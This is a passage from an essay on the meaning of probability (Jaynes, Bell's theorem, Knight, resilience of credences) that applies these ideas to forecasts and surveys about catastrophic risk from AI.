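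But two equal credences can have different grounds. Take an ordinary coin and Yudkowsky's coin, which lands on one side 80 per cent of the time, though you don't know which side. Your credence in heads on the first toss is 0.5 for both. After a thousand tosses, the ordinary coin will have landed heads about 500 times, and Yudkowsky's about 200 or 800 times. An ordinary coin turns over so quickly that tiny differences in the toss change the result, so almost any natural mixture of tosses gives about half heads. The physics of tossing therefore supports the 0.5 for the ordinary coin, while the 0.5 for Yudkowsky's coin rests only on your ignorance of which side it favours. Loewer's side would call the ordinary coin's 0.5 a chance and Jaynes would call it a well-founded prediction of a frequency, though they could agree about everything the coin does.

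### Jaynes and Bell's theorem

Quantum mechanics is a more serious challenge, because its probabilities don't obviously come from ignorance of anything. Albert Einstein thought they did. In 1935 he, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen considered two particles that have interacted and then moved far apart. An experimenter can choose at the last moment which of two quantities to measure on one particle, and the result lets her predict with certainty what the same measurement on the other will show. No signal could reach the second particle in time, so the three concluded that it had definite values for both quantities all along, and that quantum mechanics must be incomplete because it doesn't include both.

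Niels Bohr replied that the theory was complete. Jaynes thought both men were right, because Einstein was describing the physical world and Bohr what people can know about it. In his view, the standard interpretation mixed the two into "a nasty omelette".

In 1964, the physicist John Bell found a way to test Einstein's idea. The test works like a game. Alice and Bob are in laboratories far apart, and each receives one particle from a pair. Each tosses a coin to choose between two measurements, each of which gives +1 or −1. They win if their results match, except that when both coins land tails, they win only if their results differ.

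Suppose every particle carries a ready-made result for each measurement. Call Alice's two results A and A′, and Bob's B and B′, where A′ and B′ are for tails. To be sure of winning whatever the coins do, Alice and Bob need A = B, A = B′ and A′ = B, but A′ different from B′. The first three conditions make all four results equal, which rules out the fourth. At most three of the four can hold, so in the long run Alice and Bob can't win more than 75 per cent of rounds. Quantum mechanics predicts that with suitable particles and measurements they will win about 85 per cent.

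Physicists usually express the limit as a sum:

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the average of the sum can't be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts up to 2√2, or about 2.83. *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem* (Gill, 2012) describes an experiment at Innsbruck that measured 2.73 with about 15,000 pairs of photons, equivalent to winning 84 per cent of rounds. However, only about one in twenty of the photons detected on each side had a detected partner on the other, so the pairs might have been unrepresentative.

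Later experiments closed this loophole while keeping the two sides too far apart to exchange signals in time. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (Gill, Helland and Jongejan, 2026) reviews four of them, from 2015 to 2017. A group in Delft used diamonds 1,280 metres apart. If the particles had carried ready-made results, the probability of a violation at least as large as the one in Delft would have been 3.9 per cent, so the experiment gave only modest evidence against ready-made results. For a group in Vienna, that probability was less than 1 in 10³⁰.

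Under two assumptions, the theorem and the experiments together rule out local hidden variables. *Hidden variables* are details missing from quantum mechanics that would settle the results. They are *local* if neither side of the experiment can influence the other faster than light. The assumptions are that a description of the experiment can consistently include the results of measurements nobody made, and that the choice of measurement is independent of the hidden details. At least one of these assumptions, or locality, must be false, but Gill and colleagues stress that the experiments don't show which.

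Jaynes thought that Bell had made two hidden assumptions. The first concerns a formula at the centre of the argument. Let A and B now be the results that Alice and Bob actually get, a and b the measurements they choose, and λ (lambda) the hidden variables. Bell wrote

P(A and B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ)

The rules of probability alone give P(A | B, a, b, λ) for the first factor on the right and P(B | a, b, λ) for the second. Jaynes believed Bell had left Bob's result and choice out of Alice's factor, and Alice's choice out of Bob's, because Bell mistook conditional probabilities for physical influences. Jaynes compared the two results to two draws from an urn, and concluded that learning one result changes what we can infer about the other without any physical influence travelling faster than light between Alice and Bob.

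*On Bell-Like Inequalities for Testing Local Realism* (2014) distinguishes two readings of this objection. On the simple reading, Jaynes accuses Bell of breaking a rule of probability. On the more generous reading, Jaynes saw the extra hypothesis in Bell's formula but denied that it correctly expresses locality.

The first accusation fails. In *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem*, Potvin compares Bell's formula with a calculation for three dice. In general, the probability of a combined result has to allow for the possibility that one die's result carries information about another's. Someone who knows that the dice were thoroughly shaken and rolled a long way can multiply three separate probabilities instead. This adds physical information without breaking any rule, as Bell did when he added the hypothesis that the influences are local.

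*J.S. Bell's Concept of Local Causality* (Norsen, 2007) gives Bell's own example, which also answers the more generous reading. You can infer from the ringing of a kitchen timer that an egg is ready, although the ringing doesn't cook the egg. But if you already know that the egg was nearly boiled a second earlier, the ringing adds nothing. Bell therefore understood the difference between inference and influence. His λ stands for a description of the particles complete enough to make the distant result redundant, if all influences are local. Such a description exists for Jaynes's urn, because once you know the colour of the first ball, seeing the second adds no information about it. For Alice and Bob's particles, the experiments show that no such description can account for the results, unless the choice of measurement is somehow linked to λ.

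Jaynes's second complaint was that Bell had overlooked some local theories, particularly those in which λ changes over time. At the conference where Jaynes presented his paper, he learned of a proof by the physicist Steve Gull that nobody can program two separate computers to reproduce the quantum results. Jaynes admitted that this proof might be more cogent than Bell's argument, and asked for a year to look for its hidden assumptions. Gill (2020), in *Gull's theorem revisited*, found a gap in Gull's outline and filled it, partly by giving both computers the same supply of random numbers. The result counts against Jaynes's suggestion, because the computers can contain synchronized clocks and run programs in which λ changes at any speed.

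Jaynes's complaint about probability has some support. In *Local Causality, Probability and Explanation*, Healey (2016) argues that Bell relied on unstated assumptions about probability that fail when physicists apply quantum mechanics to these experiments. His own account involves no action faster than light, though he concedes that it is in tension with the idea that an event's direct causes and effects are nearby. So some of the dispute is still about what probabilities mean. But Einstein's simplest hope, that the particles carry their results with them, conflicts with the evidence unless the particles' properties are somehow correlated with the experimenters' choices.

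### What quantum mechanics leaves open

It doesn't follow that the world contains chance. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and follow deterministic paths. Potvin explains that its probabilities come from how the particles were distributed at the start, and that Bohmians accept faster-than-light influences that nobody can use to send a message. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) explains that this process is deterministic from the outside, although a person inside a branch experiences a random result she couldn't have predicted.

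A third way to keep determinism is to suppose that events in the distant past fixed both the particles' properties and Alice and Bob's coin tosses in just the right combination. Gill rejects this because it would undermine experiments of every kind. If such coincidences were possible, doctors testing a drug could never trust a coin toss to divide their patients fairly.

Gill believes that quantum randomness is real and irreducible, and that some events have no cause that explains why they turned out one way instead of another. He finds this easier to accept than hidden influences that leave no other trace. He also cites a proof that if results break Bell's limit and nobody can use them to send signals faster than light, the world is not deterministic. A Bohmian would answer that people can't send signals because they can't know or control the particles' exact positions, and that the outcomes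 are settled all the same. Gill and his colleagues accept the same mathematics and data but disagree with one another. Helland prefers an interpretation based on what observers can know, and Jongejan proposes a new model with hidden variables.

QBism, which the physicists Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack developed partly from Jaynes's ideas, treats every quantum probability as someone's credence, even a probability of 0 or 1. But QBists don't share Jaynes's belief that these probabilities reflect ignorance of hidden details that settle a measurement's result. So someone can deny that chances exist as physical quantities and still doubt that the result was settled in advance.

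Belief in chance is therefore not a fallacy in itself. Someone who says "I can't tell when this atom will decay, so it is a matter of chance" commits form B. Gill doesn't, because he argues from experiments that rule out a whole class of hidden causes, and then compares what people would have to believe to keep the rest. He may still be wrong, since physicists have not settled which interpretation is true. But a Bohmian who disagrees has to dispute his premises or his comparison, rather than accuse him of confusing his own mind with the world.

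### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers have to deal with uncertainty without waiting for physicists to agree. They commonly divide it into *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from variability, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. For a bridge, they would usually class uncertainty about next year's strongest gust of wind as aleatory, and uncertainty about the quality of the steel in a particular beam as epistemic.

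In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the person building a model sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or improving the model, and aleatory if she sees none. The distinction therefore depends on the model and on what its maker can do, though the labels sound like a division between chance and credence. An engineer designing a building may treat the strength of its concrete as variable from one batch to the next. Once the building is standing, the concrete has a definite strength, which she can measure by drilling out a sample. Machine-learning researchers use the same terms and face the same problem. If a program predicts rain from temperature alone, much of the remaining uncertainty may count as aleatory until somebody gives it the air pressure as well.

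Potvin's dice example illustrates how Jaynes would have described this. The dice obey the laws of motion, and a modeller who calls them aleatory has sensibly chosen not to track every bounce. She would commit the mind projection fallacy if she mistook that choice for evidence that the bounces have no causes.

The distinction is still useful, because ignorance can link events that have no effect on each other. Suppose that ten bridges each have a 10 per cent probability of collapsing in a severe storm. If the causes are independent, such as separate gusts at each bridge, the probability that at least one will fall is about 65 per cent, and the probability that all ten will is one in ten billion. Now suppose that all ten share a design, and that engineers have a credence of 0.1 that it contains a flaw that would bring them all down. Each bridge still has a 10 per cent probability of falling,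 but the probability that all ten will fall is now also 10 per cent. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that engineers can miss such connections if they misjudge the character of the uncertainty. The same applies to AI when a company runs thousands of copies of one model, since a hidden flaw in one is probably in all of them.

### How much of the uncertainty about AI could be chance

If quantum events are a matter of chance, some of that chance probably affects events on a human scale. Weather magnifies small disturbances, so microscopic differences could grow over weeks into a different pattern of storms. A typhoon that shut down chip factories in Taiwan could delay AI development by months. Computers involve less chance than the term "random" suggests. Programs usually use a fixed rule to calculate the "random" numbers that set a new model's starting values or select among a chatbot's likely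 words. Anyone who knows the rule and its starting point can generate the same numbers again.

Much of the disagreement about p(doom) comes from ignorance of how AI systems work rather than from chance in the world. For example, one of the four steps in Growiec and Prettner's formula is the probability that a powerful AI would have goals at odds with human flourishing. This depends heavily on how training shapes a system's goals, and on whether safety methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Researchers don't know the answers, but that isn't evidence that the answers are a matter of chance, just as a student's ignorance of her exam result isn't evidence that the result is random.

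Under Lewis's way of averaging over possible chances, two people can arrive at the same figure while disagreeing about whether the uncertainty is in the world. One person might be certain that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Another might have a credence of 0.1 that the present course makes catastrophe inevitable and 0.9 that it makes it impossible. Both will say "10 per cent", but only the second thinks that the outcome is already settled and that research could reveal it. Hardly anyone can be certain of such a chance, because no physical theory gives one for catastrophe from AI as nuclear physics does for the decay of tritium.

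People worried about AI sometimes say that AI companies are rolling dice with humanity's future, and sceptics sometimes say that technology is too random to be worth forecasting. Both claims are harmless as figures of speech. But if the only reason for either is that nobody can predict how AI will turn out, the speaker has inferred that the outcome is a matter of chance from the fact that they can't tell what it will be. Anyone who means either claim literally needs to identify events that are not yet settled, such as next year's storms or perhaps human choices, and show that they could change whether a catastrophe happens, not just when.

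## How much evidence stands behind a probability

If a probability only describes what somebody knows, it can seem to leave out how much they know. A doctor who has given a drug to a thousand patients may put the probability that it will help the next one at 50 per cent. A stranger who has never heard of the drug may also say 50 per cent, because she has no reason to lean either way. The two figures look the same, although only the doctor's rests on evidence. Someone who believes that the drug has a probability of its own can reply that the doctor has measured it and the stranger has guessed. Jaynes didn't believe this, so he needed a different answer.

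### The penny and Mars

Jaynes gave his answer in "The Ap distribution and rule of succession", chapter 18 of his 2003 textbook. In the book, an imaginary robot reasons by the rules of probability. For each new problem, it has to search through everything it has ever learned, which takes longer as it learns more. Jaynes wanted the robot to be able to remember its conclusions and forget most of the details behind them, as people do. Storing one probability for each claim isn't enough, because the robot couldn't work out from that number alone how much to revise it when new evidence came in.

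Jaynes gave a probability of about 1/2 both to the claim that a penny he had carefully examined would land heads and to the claim that there was once life on Mars. If the penny landed tails five times in a row, he would still give heads 1/2 on the next toss, but a single new fact about Mars could completely change the probability he gave to past life there.

To describe this difference, he introduced an unusual kind of proposition. Let A be a claim and E some evidence. For each number p from 0 to 1, A_p is the proposition that the probability of A is p, regardless of anything else one may know:

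P(A | A_p, E) = p

Someone who accepted A_p for p = 0.7 would have a credence of 0.7 in A, and further evidence wouldn't change it. (As with Lewis's principle, E can't include news of the result itself.)

The robot doesn't know which A_p to accept, so it spreads its belief over all of them. P(A_p | E) is a curve that is higher at the values of p the robot favours, and the area under it is 1. To find its credence in A, the robot averages p over this curve:

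P(A | E) = ∫ P(A | A_p, E) P(A_p | E) dp = ∫ p · P(A_p | E) dp

The curve for the penny is a narrow spike at 0.5, while the curve for Mars is low and broad but also averages 0.5. The robot can now discard the evidence and keep the curve. A credence with a narrow curve has high *resilience*, meaning that new evidence would change it little. John Maynard Keynes had earlier drawn a similar distinction between which side the evidence favours and how much evidence there is.

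The formula looks like Lewis's average over possible chances, and many statisticians would treat p as an unknown property of the coin. Jaynes instead imagined an outer robot that reasons about the world and an inner robot that reasons about the outer robot's beliefs. A_p is a proposition that the inner robot reasons about. The interpretation makes little practical difference for a coin, because p can stand for the share of heads in a very long run of tosses. It matters more for Mars, because either there was life on the planet or there wasn't. Someone who interpreted the broad curve as a set of guesses about Mars's own probability would commit the mind projection fallacy.

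### Three seeds

Suppose a novice and a seed merchant each have a credence of 0.5 that the next seed from a packet will sprout. The novice knows nothing about the seeds and finds every sprouting rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The merchant started out the same way but has since planted 998 seeds of this variety, and 499 of them sprouted.

Statisticians often describe such curves with the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its average is a/(a + b). The novice's flat curve is Beta(1,1), and the merchant's is Beta(500,500). They plant three seeds and all three sprout. Given A_p, the probability of this is p³, so by Bayes' theorem each of them multiplies the curve by p³ and rescales it to keep the area at 1. In general, after s successes in n trials,

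new credence = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

The novice's credence that a fourth seed will sprout rises to 4/5, or 0.80. The merchant's becomes 503/1,003, which is still about 0.50.

| | Novice, Beta(1,1) | Merchant, Beta(500,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the next seed will sprout | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credence that the next three will all sprout | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Credence in a fourth, after three have sprouted | 0.80 | 0.50 |
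| Probability of guessing the fourth correctly after watching any three | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The novice and the merchant disagreed before they planted anything, although they gave a single seed the same probability of sprouting. The novice gave three seeds all sprouting a probability of 1/4, the average of p³ over her flat curve. The merchant gave it about 1/8, the probability of three heads from a fair coin. A state of knowledge includes credences about many claims, so two people can agree on one claim and disagree on others.

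If the novice and the merchant must bet on a single seed immediately, they should accept the same odds. But if they can watch three seeds first, the novice can expect to guess the fourth correctly 70 per cent of the time instead of 50, while the merchant gains almost nothing. When a credence has low resilience, it is often worth looking for more evidence before acting on it.

### Events that happen only once

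With a flat starting curve, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the "rule of succession" that Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the probability that the sun would rise tomorrow. The philosopher John Norton points out that Laplace assumed that sunrises are independent events. More exactly, they have to be independent once p is fixed, like seeds from the same packet.

An event that can happen only once has no earlier trials to count, so the rule gives it a probability of 1/2. The rule would therefore give 1/2 each to advanced AI destroying humanity, making humanity far richer, and leaving things much as they are. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 1.5.

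The question of how far new evidence would move a credence does carry over. Jaynes held that probabilities express inferences about individual cases, so on his account people can have credences about unique events. They can also work out how resilient those credences are by considering how particular pieces of evidence would change them. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that Mars once had life, and a planned mission will look for a certain chemical. She gives the mission a 90 per cent probability of finding it if there was life, and 30 per cent if there wasn't. A positive result would raise her credence to 0.75, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.13.

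She expects a positive result with a probability of 0.6, so the average of her possible later credences is (0.6 × 0.75) + (0.4 × 0.125), which is 0.5 again. The average always matches the current credence when people follow Bayes' theorem. If she expected the mission to raise her credence on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. Low resilience therefore doesn't favour either direction. A sceptic who says that a 10 per cent p(doom) rests on little evidence may well be right, but hasn't yet given a reason to lower it, and a worrier can't raise it on the same grounds.

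Resilience also depends on the kind of evidence that comes in. Jaynes's credence in heads would hardly change after a run of five tails, but it would change if he saw how the coin had landed. And a credence may fail to move because its holder is stubborn, whereas the merchant's hardly moves because he has already taken 998 seeds into account.

### A number or a range

Some philosophers and economists think that people with very little evidence shouldn't give a single probability. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour they choose.

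No credences fit these choices. If you prefer the first urn when betting on red, your credence in drawing red from the second must be below 0.5, and the same goes for black. But a ball from the second urn must be red or black, so the two credences must add up to 1. Ellsberg found that some thoughtful people kept to their choices even after he showed them the conflict. One of them was the statistician Leonard Savage, who had drawn up the rules that such choices break.

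The rival view, *imprecise probability*, represents a person's state of knowledge as a set of credences, such as every number from 0.2 to 0.8. The stranger, who has no idea whether the drug helps, then doesn't have to claim that it is exactly as likely to help as not. The view also avoids numbers that depend on how somebody happened to list the possibilities, as with the three futures for AI. Jaynes's curve is little help to someone who finds a single number too precise, because she then has to justify a whole curve. The novice's flat curve commits her to a probability of exactly 0.25 that three seeds will all sprout, which is oddly definite for a person who knows nothing about them.

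But ranges have problems too. If the novice starts with every possible beta curve, her range for the next seed runs from 0 to 1. It stays that wide after three successes, and would after a million, because the set includes curves that even a million seeds barely affect. If she allows only curves for which a + b = 2, three successes narrow her range to between 0.6 and 1, but then she needs a reason for choosing 2. The ends of her range are also as precise as any single number.

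Ranges can also lead people to turn down a sure gain. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. Someone whose credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 might reject each bet in turn, because each has an expected loss at one end of the range. Anyone with a single credence would accept at least one. Defenders of ranges answer that the person should consider the two bets together. The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out that with Ellsberg's urns you can toss a fair coin to choose your colour, which makes your probability of winning 0.5 whichever urn you use.

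The objections about bets apply more strongly to making decisions with a range than to reporting one. A forecaster can report "between 2 and 20 per cent" to show how unsure she is and still choose a single number when she has to act. The width of her range, like the width of Jaynes's curve, describes her state of knowledge rather than a property of the future.

### How the question changes the answer

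Surveys about AI suggest that many people don't have a credence, or a range of them, before anyone asks, although both sides of this dispute usually assume they do.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. AI has changed so much since then that the answers are now more useful as evidence about surveys than as forecasts. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The respondents' averaged probability curves reached 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because an occupation consists of tasks.

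According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the organizers assigned respondents to questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. But the questions differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The one about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

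The format of the question affected forecasts even when the milestone was the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of reaching a milestone, and the other half for their probabilities at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that could do every task, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Someone with a settled view would have given matching answers in both formats.

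The same thing had happened in 2016, when the dates were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander suggests that many of the experts made up an opinion on the spot. They might have built a robot arm or a vision program without ever thinking about when machines would surpass people at everything. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll, more of whom supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals".

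Wording also affected answers about extinction, though much less. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, but it was 10 per cent when Grace and colleagues specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. The means, 16.2 and 19.4 per cent, were closer, and the medians probably exaggerate the effect because people tend to answer in round numbers.

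Members of the public gave far less stable answers. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger's team asked several hundred people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 per cent. The team then showed the same people examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 probability of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

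Moving a credence that far would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 600,000 to 1 against extinction, and a fact about lightning is not such strong evidence about AI. The respondents may have meant "very unlikely" both times and looked for a number that sounded right. When the team removed the smallest examples, several people chose the lowest number remaining. Because the team changed the format and added examples at the same time, the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

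It also doesn't show which answer was better. Examples can help. Karger asked Rodriguez for the probability that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. At the time of the interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or on superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions).

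Sensitivity to wording is different from low resilience. The novice's credence should change a lot when three seeds sprout, but not when someone asks for odds instead of a percentage. When people's answers change with the wording, readers can't treat the published number as the average of a curve those people have in mind, because they may have no settled curve. Grace and colleagues concede that such effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even their combined forecasts.

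Newer surveys use more careful definitions, but readers still have to check the exact question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters in 2047.

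The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing this century that AGI exists. The experts' median probability that it will not agree is 20 per cent, so someone who held both median views would not reach an overall credence of 50 per cent until some time between 2050 and 2065. The forecast is also about the panel's vote, which might come before or after AGI arrives.

In an earlier report from the same panel, the average expert predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute at first mistakenly reported this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, and corrected the text after readers objected. An expert could predict 23 per cent because she was sure that about a quarter of her colleagues would choose "rapid", or because she gave a 23 per cent probability to progress so fast that all of them would.

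Alexander considers such forecasts better than nothing, even though the 2022 survey did badly and the order in which experts expected AI to master various tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with what happened. He worries more about how people react when they hear that nobody knows. Some conclude that AI must be a long way off because it isn't certain to arrive soon, and others conclude that it must be coming soon because it isn't certain to be a long way off.

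## From "nobody knows" to "nobody can know"

Both groups begin by admitting ignorance about when AI will arrive and end with a forecast that the admission doesn't support. People argue in a similar way about whether AI will be dangerous. The argument often takes up only a sentence or two, and its steps are easier to judge as a list:

1. Nobody can predict where AI is heading.
2. So its future is unknowable.
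3. So forecasts about it are worthless.
4. So we may carry on as we are. (Some people conclude instead that we must stop.)

The opening claim is about people and the evidence they have today. If it means that nobody can say confidently what AI will be doing in 2050, hardly anyone on either side would dispute it. Calling the future "unknowable" is a stronger claim, because it means that people couldn't know the future no matter what they learned. Today's ignorance can't establish that. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never find out what the stars are made of, but about 25 years later physicists were finding out by analysing starlight. Repeating Comte's mistake comes close to form B, because it treats the limits of people's knowledge as a property of the thing they don't know about.

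A forecast can also be useful without amounting to knowledge. A surgeon can't know whether a patient will survive an operation, but the patient will care whether the surgeon puts the chance of survival at 95% or 40%. Forecasts about AI would be worthless only if no existing evidence made one outcome more likely than another, which is itself a strong claim about AI.

Even if the forecasts were worthless, that wouldn't justify carrying on, because "it will probably be fine" is also a forecast. Suppose that carrying on gains 1 unit if all goes well and loses 99 if it ends in catastrophe. The expected gain is positive only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 per cent, so someone who carries on because she expects a net gain is acting as if her credence were below that, even if she never states a number. Some decision rules don't use probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst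 outcome is least bad. But that rule favours stopping if only carrying on could end in extinction, and it doesn't settle the choice if stopping could end that way too.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some evidence for a version of the argument. It cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and judges that beyond about five years they are almost useless for policy. It then asks whether governments should halt progress, or divert effort, because of risks that nobody can quantify accurately. Tetlock's finding is a good reason to treat long-range credences as tentative. But a government that decides against halting progress also relies on a view about the period beyond five years, namely that progress will do more good than harm.

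### Cowen and Alexander in March 2023

The best-known dispute about this argument took place in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The economist Tyler Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He wrote that most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", physically safe and without radical technological change, and that AI was about to burst it. Nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would bring, and Cowen thought nobody now could predict even the medium-term results of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

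Scott Alexander replied on his blog with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He used the term *safe uncertainty fallacy* for the argument that a situation is completely uncertain and will therefore be fine. Alexander put the probability of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, so he too expected humanity to survive, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and they would not find that reassuring.

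Alexander then looked for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind. Perhaps Cowen meant that no invention has ever killed everyone, so without strong evidence we should assume this one won't. Alexander replied that worriers have their own list of precedents, which he gave as about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species replaced an older one. His anthropology is rough, since some of those species coexisted for a very long time, but Cowen would still have needed a reason to prefer his list of inventions.

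Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is improbable because it is only one of many possible futures. On that reasoning, we could lower the probability that the starship is dangerous just by imagining more scenarios with friendly aliens. Catastrophe can also be fairly likely even if every specific scenario is unlikely. If there are 100 equally probable futures and 20 of them end in catastrophe by different routes, each future has a probability of 1 per cent, but the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent.

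Alexander's own rule for ignorance is no better. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and his example is "bloxors are greeblic". Like the rule of succession for events that can happen only once, this would give three rival futures a probability of 50 per cent each, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. Splitting the possibilities into "extinction" and "no extinction" is as arbitrary as splitting them into a hundred stories, so total ignorance doesn't justify a 50 per cent chance of extinction any more than it justifies assuming that AI is safe.

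Cowen had better arguments than the one Alexander attacked. He anticipated the objection that nobody would board an aeroplane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the calm of recent decades is ending with or without AI. If every option is dangerous and hard to predict, unpredictability alone can't count against one of them. This is a reasonable point, though it depends on a forecast of what would happen without AI.

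He also warned that people who argue about the future for long enough will grow pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could fall apart than how it could hold together. If clever people would produce frightening arguments whether or not AI was dangerous, the existence of such arguments has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reader who hears another one therefore has reason not to raise her credence that AI is dangerous by much, though this doesn't determine what her credence should have been before.

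Cowen also did not dismiss the danger. He supported research on *alignment*, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and had helped to fund some. But he predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, which is a judgement about the medium and long term that he said nobody could foresee. He could reply that history supports broad forecasts better than detailed ones. But extinction is also a broad outcome, so he would then have to argue with the people who worry about it.

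### The same inference towards alarm

The same ignorance doesn't by itself show that we must stop, though Alexander's starship example may tempt someone who is frightened of AI to think it does. Not knowing what a very capable AI would do is no evidence that it would kill anyone, just as not knowing what the aliens want is no evidence that they are hostile. To justify alarm, a person also needs some estimate of how probable the harm is and how bad it would be.

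In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) says he often can't tell whether people who dismiss the risk from AI think it negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. He argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of artificial superintelligence within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. He adds the principle that credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment call for urgent research and precautions.

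A critic who rejects the 1 per cent has to be more than 99 per cent sure that superintelligence won't arrive in that time, and Chappell can fairly ask how she knows. But "can't be confident" supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. If superintelligence has a 1 per cent probability and would cause extinction in one case out of ten, the probability of extinction from it is 0.1 per cent. For a loss that large, 0.1 per cent may well justify more research, which is cheap. Justifying a halt to AI would take a further argument, because a halt has drawbacks and unpredictable effects of its own. Chappell asks only for research and precautions, which is about as much as his premises support.

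### Uncertainty without similar cases

So far, the claim that nobody can know has rested on little more than the fact that nobody does know. Several writers have supported it better. The standard source in economics is Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which reserves "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't.

Frank Knight's example of measurable risk was the bursting of champagne bottles. A producer doesn't know which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can't calculate the probability of success from first principles, as he could with dice, and there aren't enough similar decisions to estimate it from their outcomes. Knight thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that the manufacturer's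 judgement is right.

Knight insisted that the manufacturer makes a judgement of probability about a unique event, although people sometimes cite Knight as though he had shown that nobody can sensibly do so. In his account, the manufacturer also judges how far to trust that estimate, and acts on both judgements. Knight suggested checking such judgements by looking at how often the same man was right in all sorts of situations, instead of looking for similar factories. Forecasting tournaments now do this by scoring people on large numbers of unrelated questions. The method has limits, since Knight thought that a person's record counts within a more or less defined field, and being right about next year's elections may not be much evidence that someone can forecast the year 2100.

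Knight's uncertainty comes from a shortage of comparable cases. He did believe that games of chance involve something undetermined in the world, and wrote that we know positively that there *is* no reason why a coin should fall heads or tails. Jaynes would have called this form B. Knight's evidence was that the calculations work, which is weak support because a fully determined toss can produce the same steady frequencies. But he didn't extend this view to business. He thought that people could in principle know so much more about the world than they do that any real inconsistency in nature makes no practical difference. Someone who says that AI involves "Knightian uncertainty" is therefore making a claim about the available records, which doesn't settle whether the outcome is open.

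If every probability is a credence, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is hard to state. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, an article on the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, notes that his approach makes the two indistinguishable. Jaynes's curves restore much of the difference. The champagne producer's curve is narrow and the manufacturer's is broad, although both describe what someone knows.

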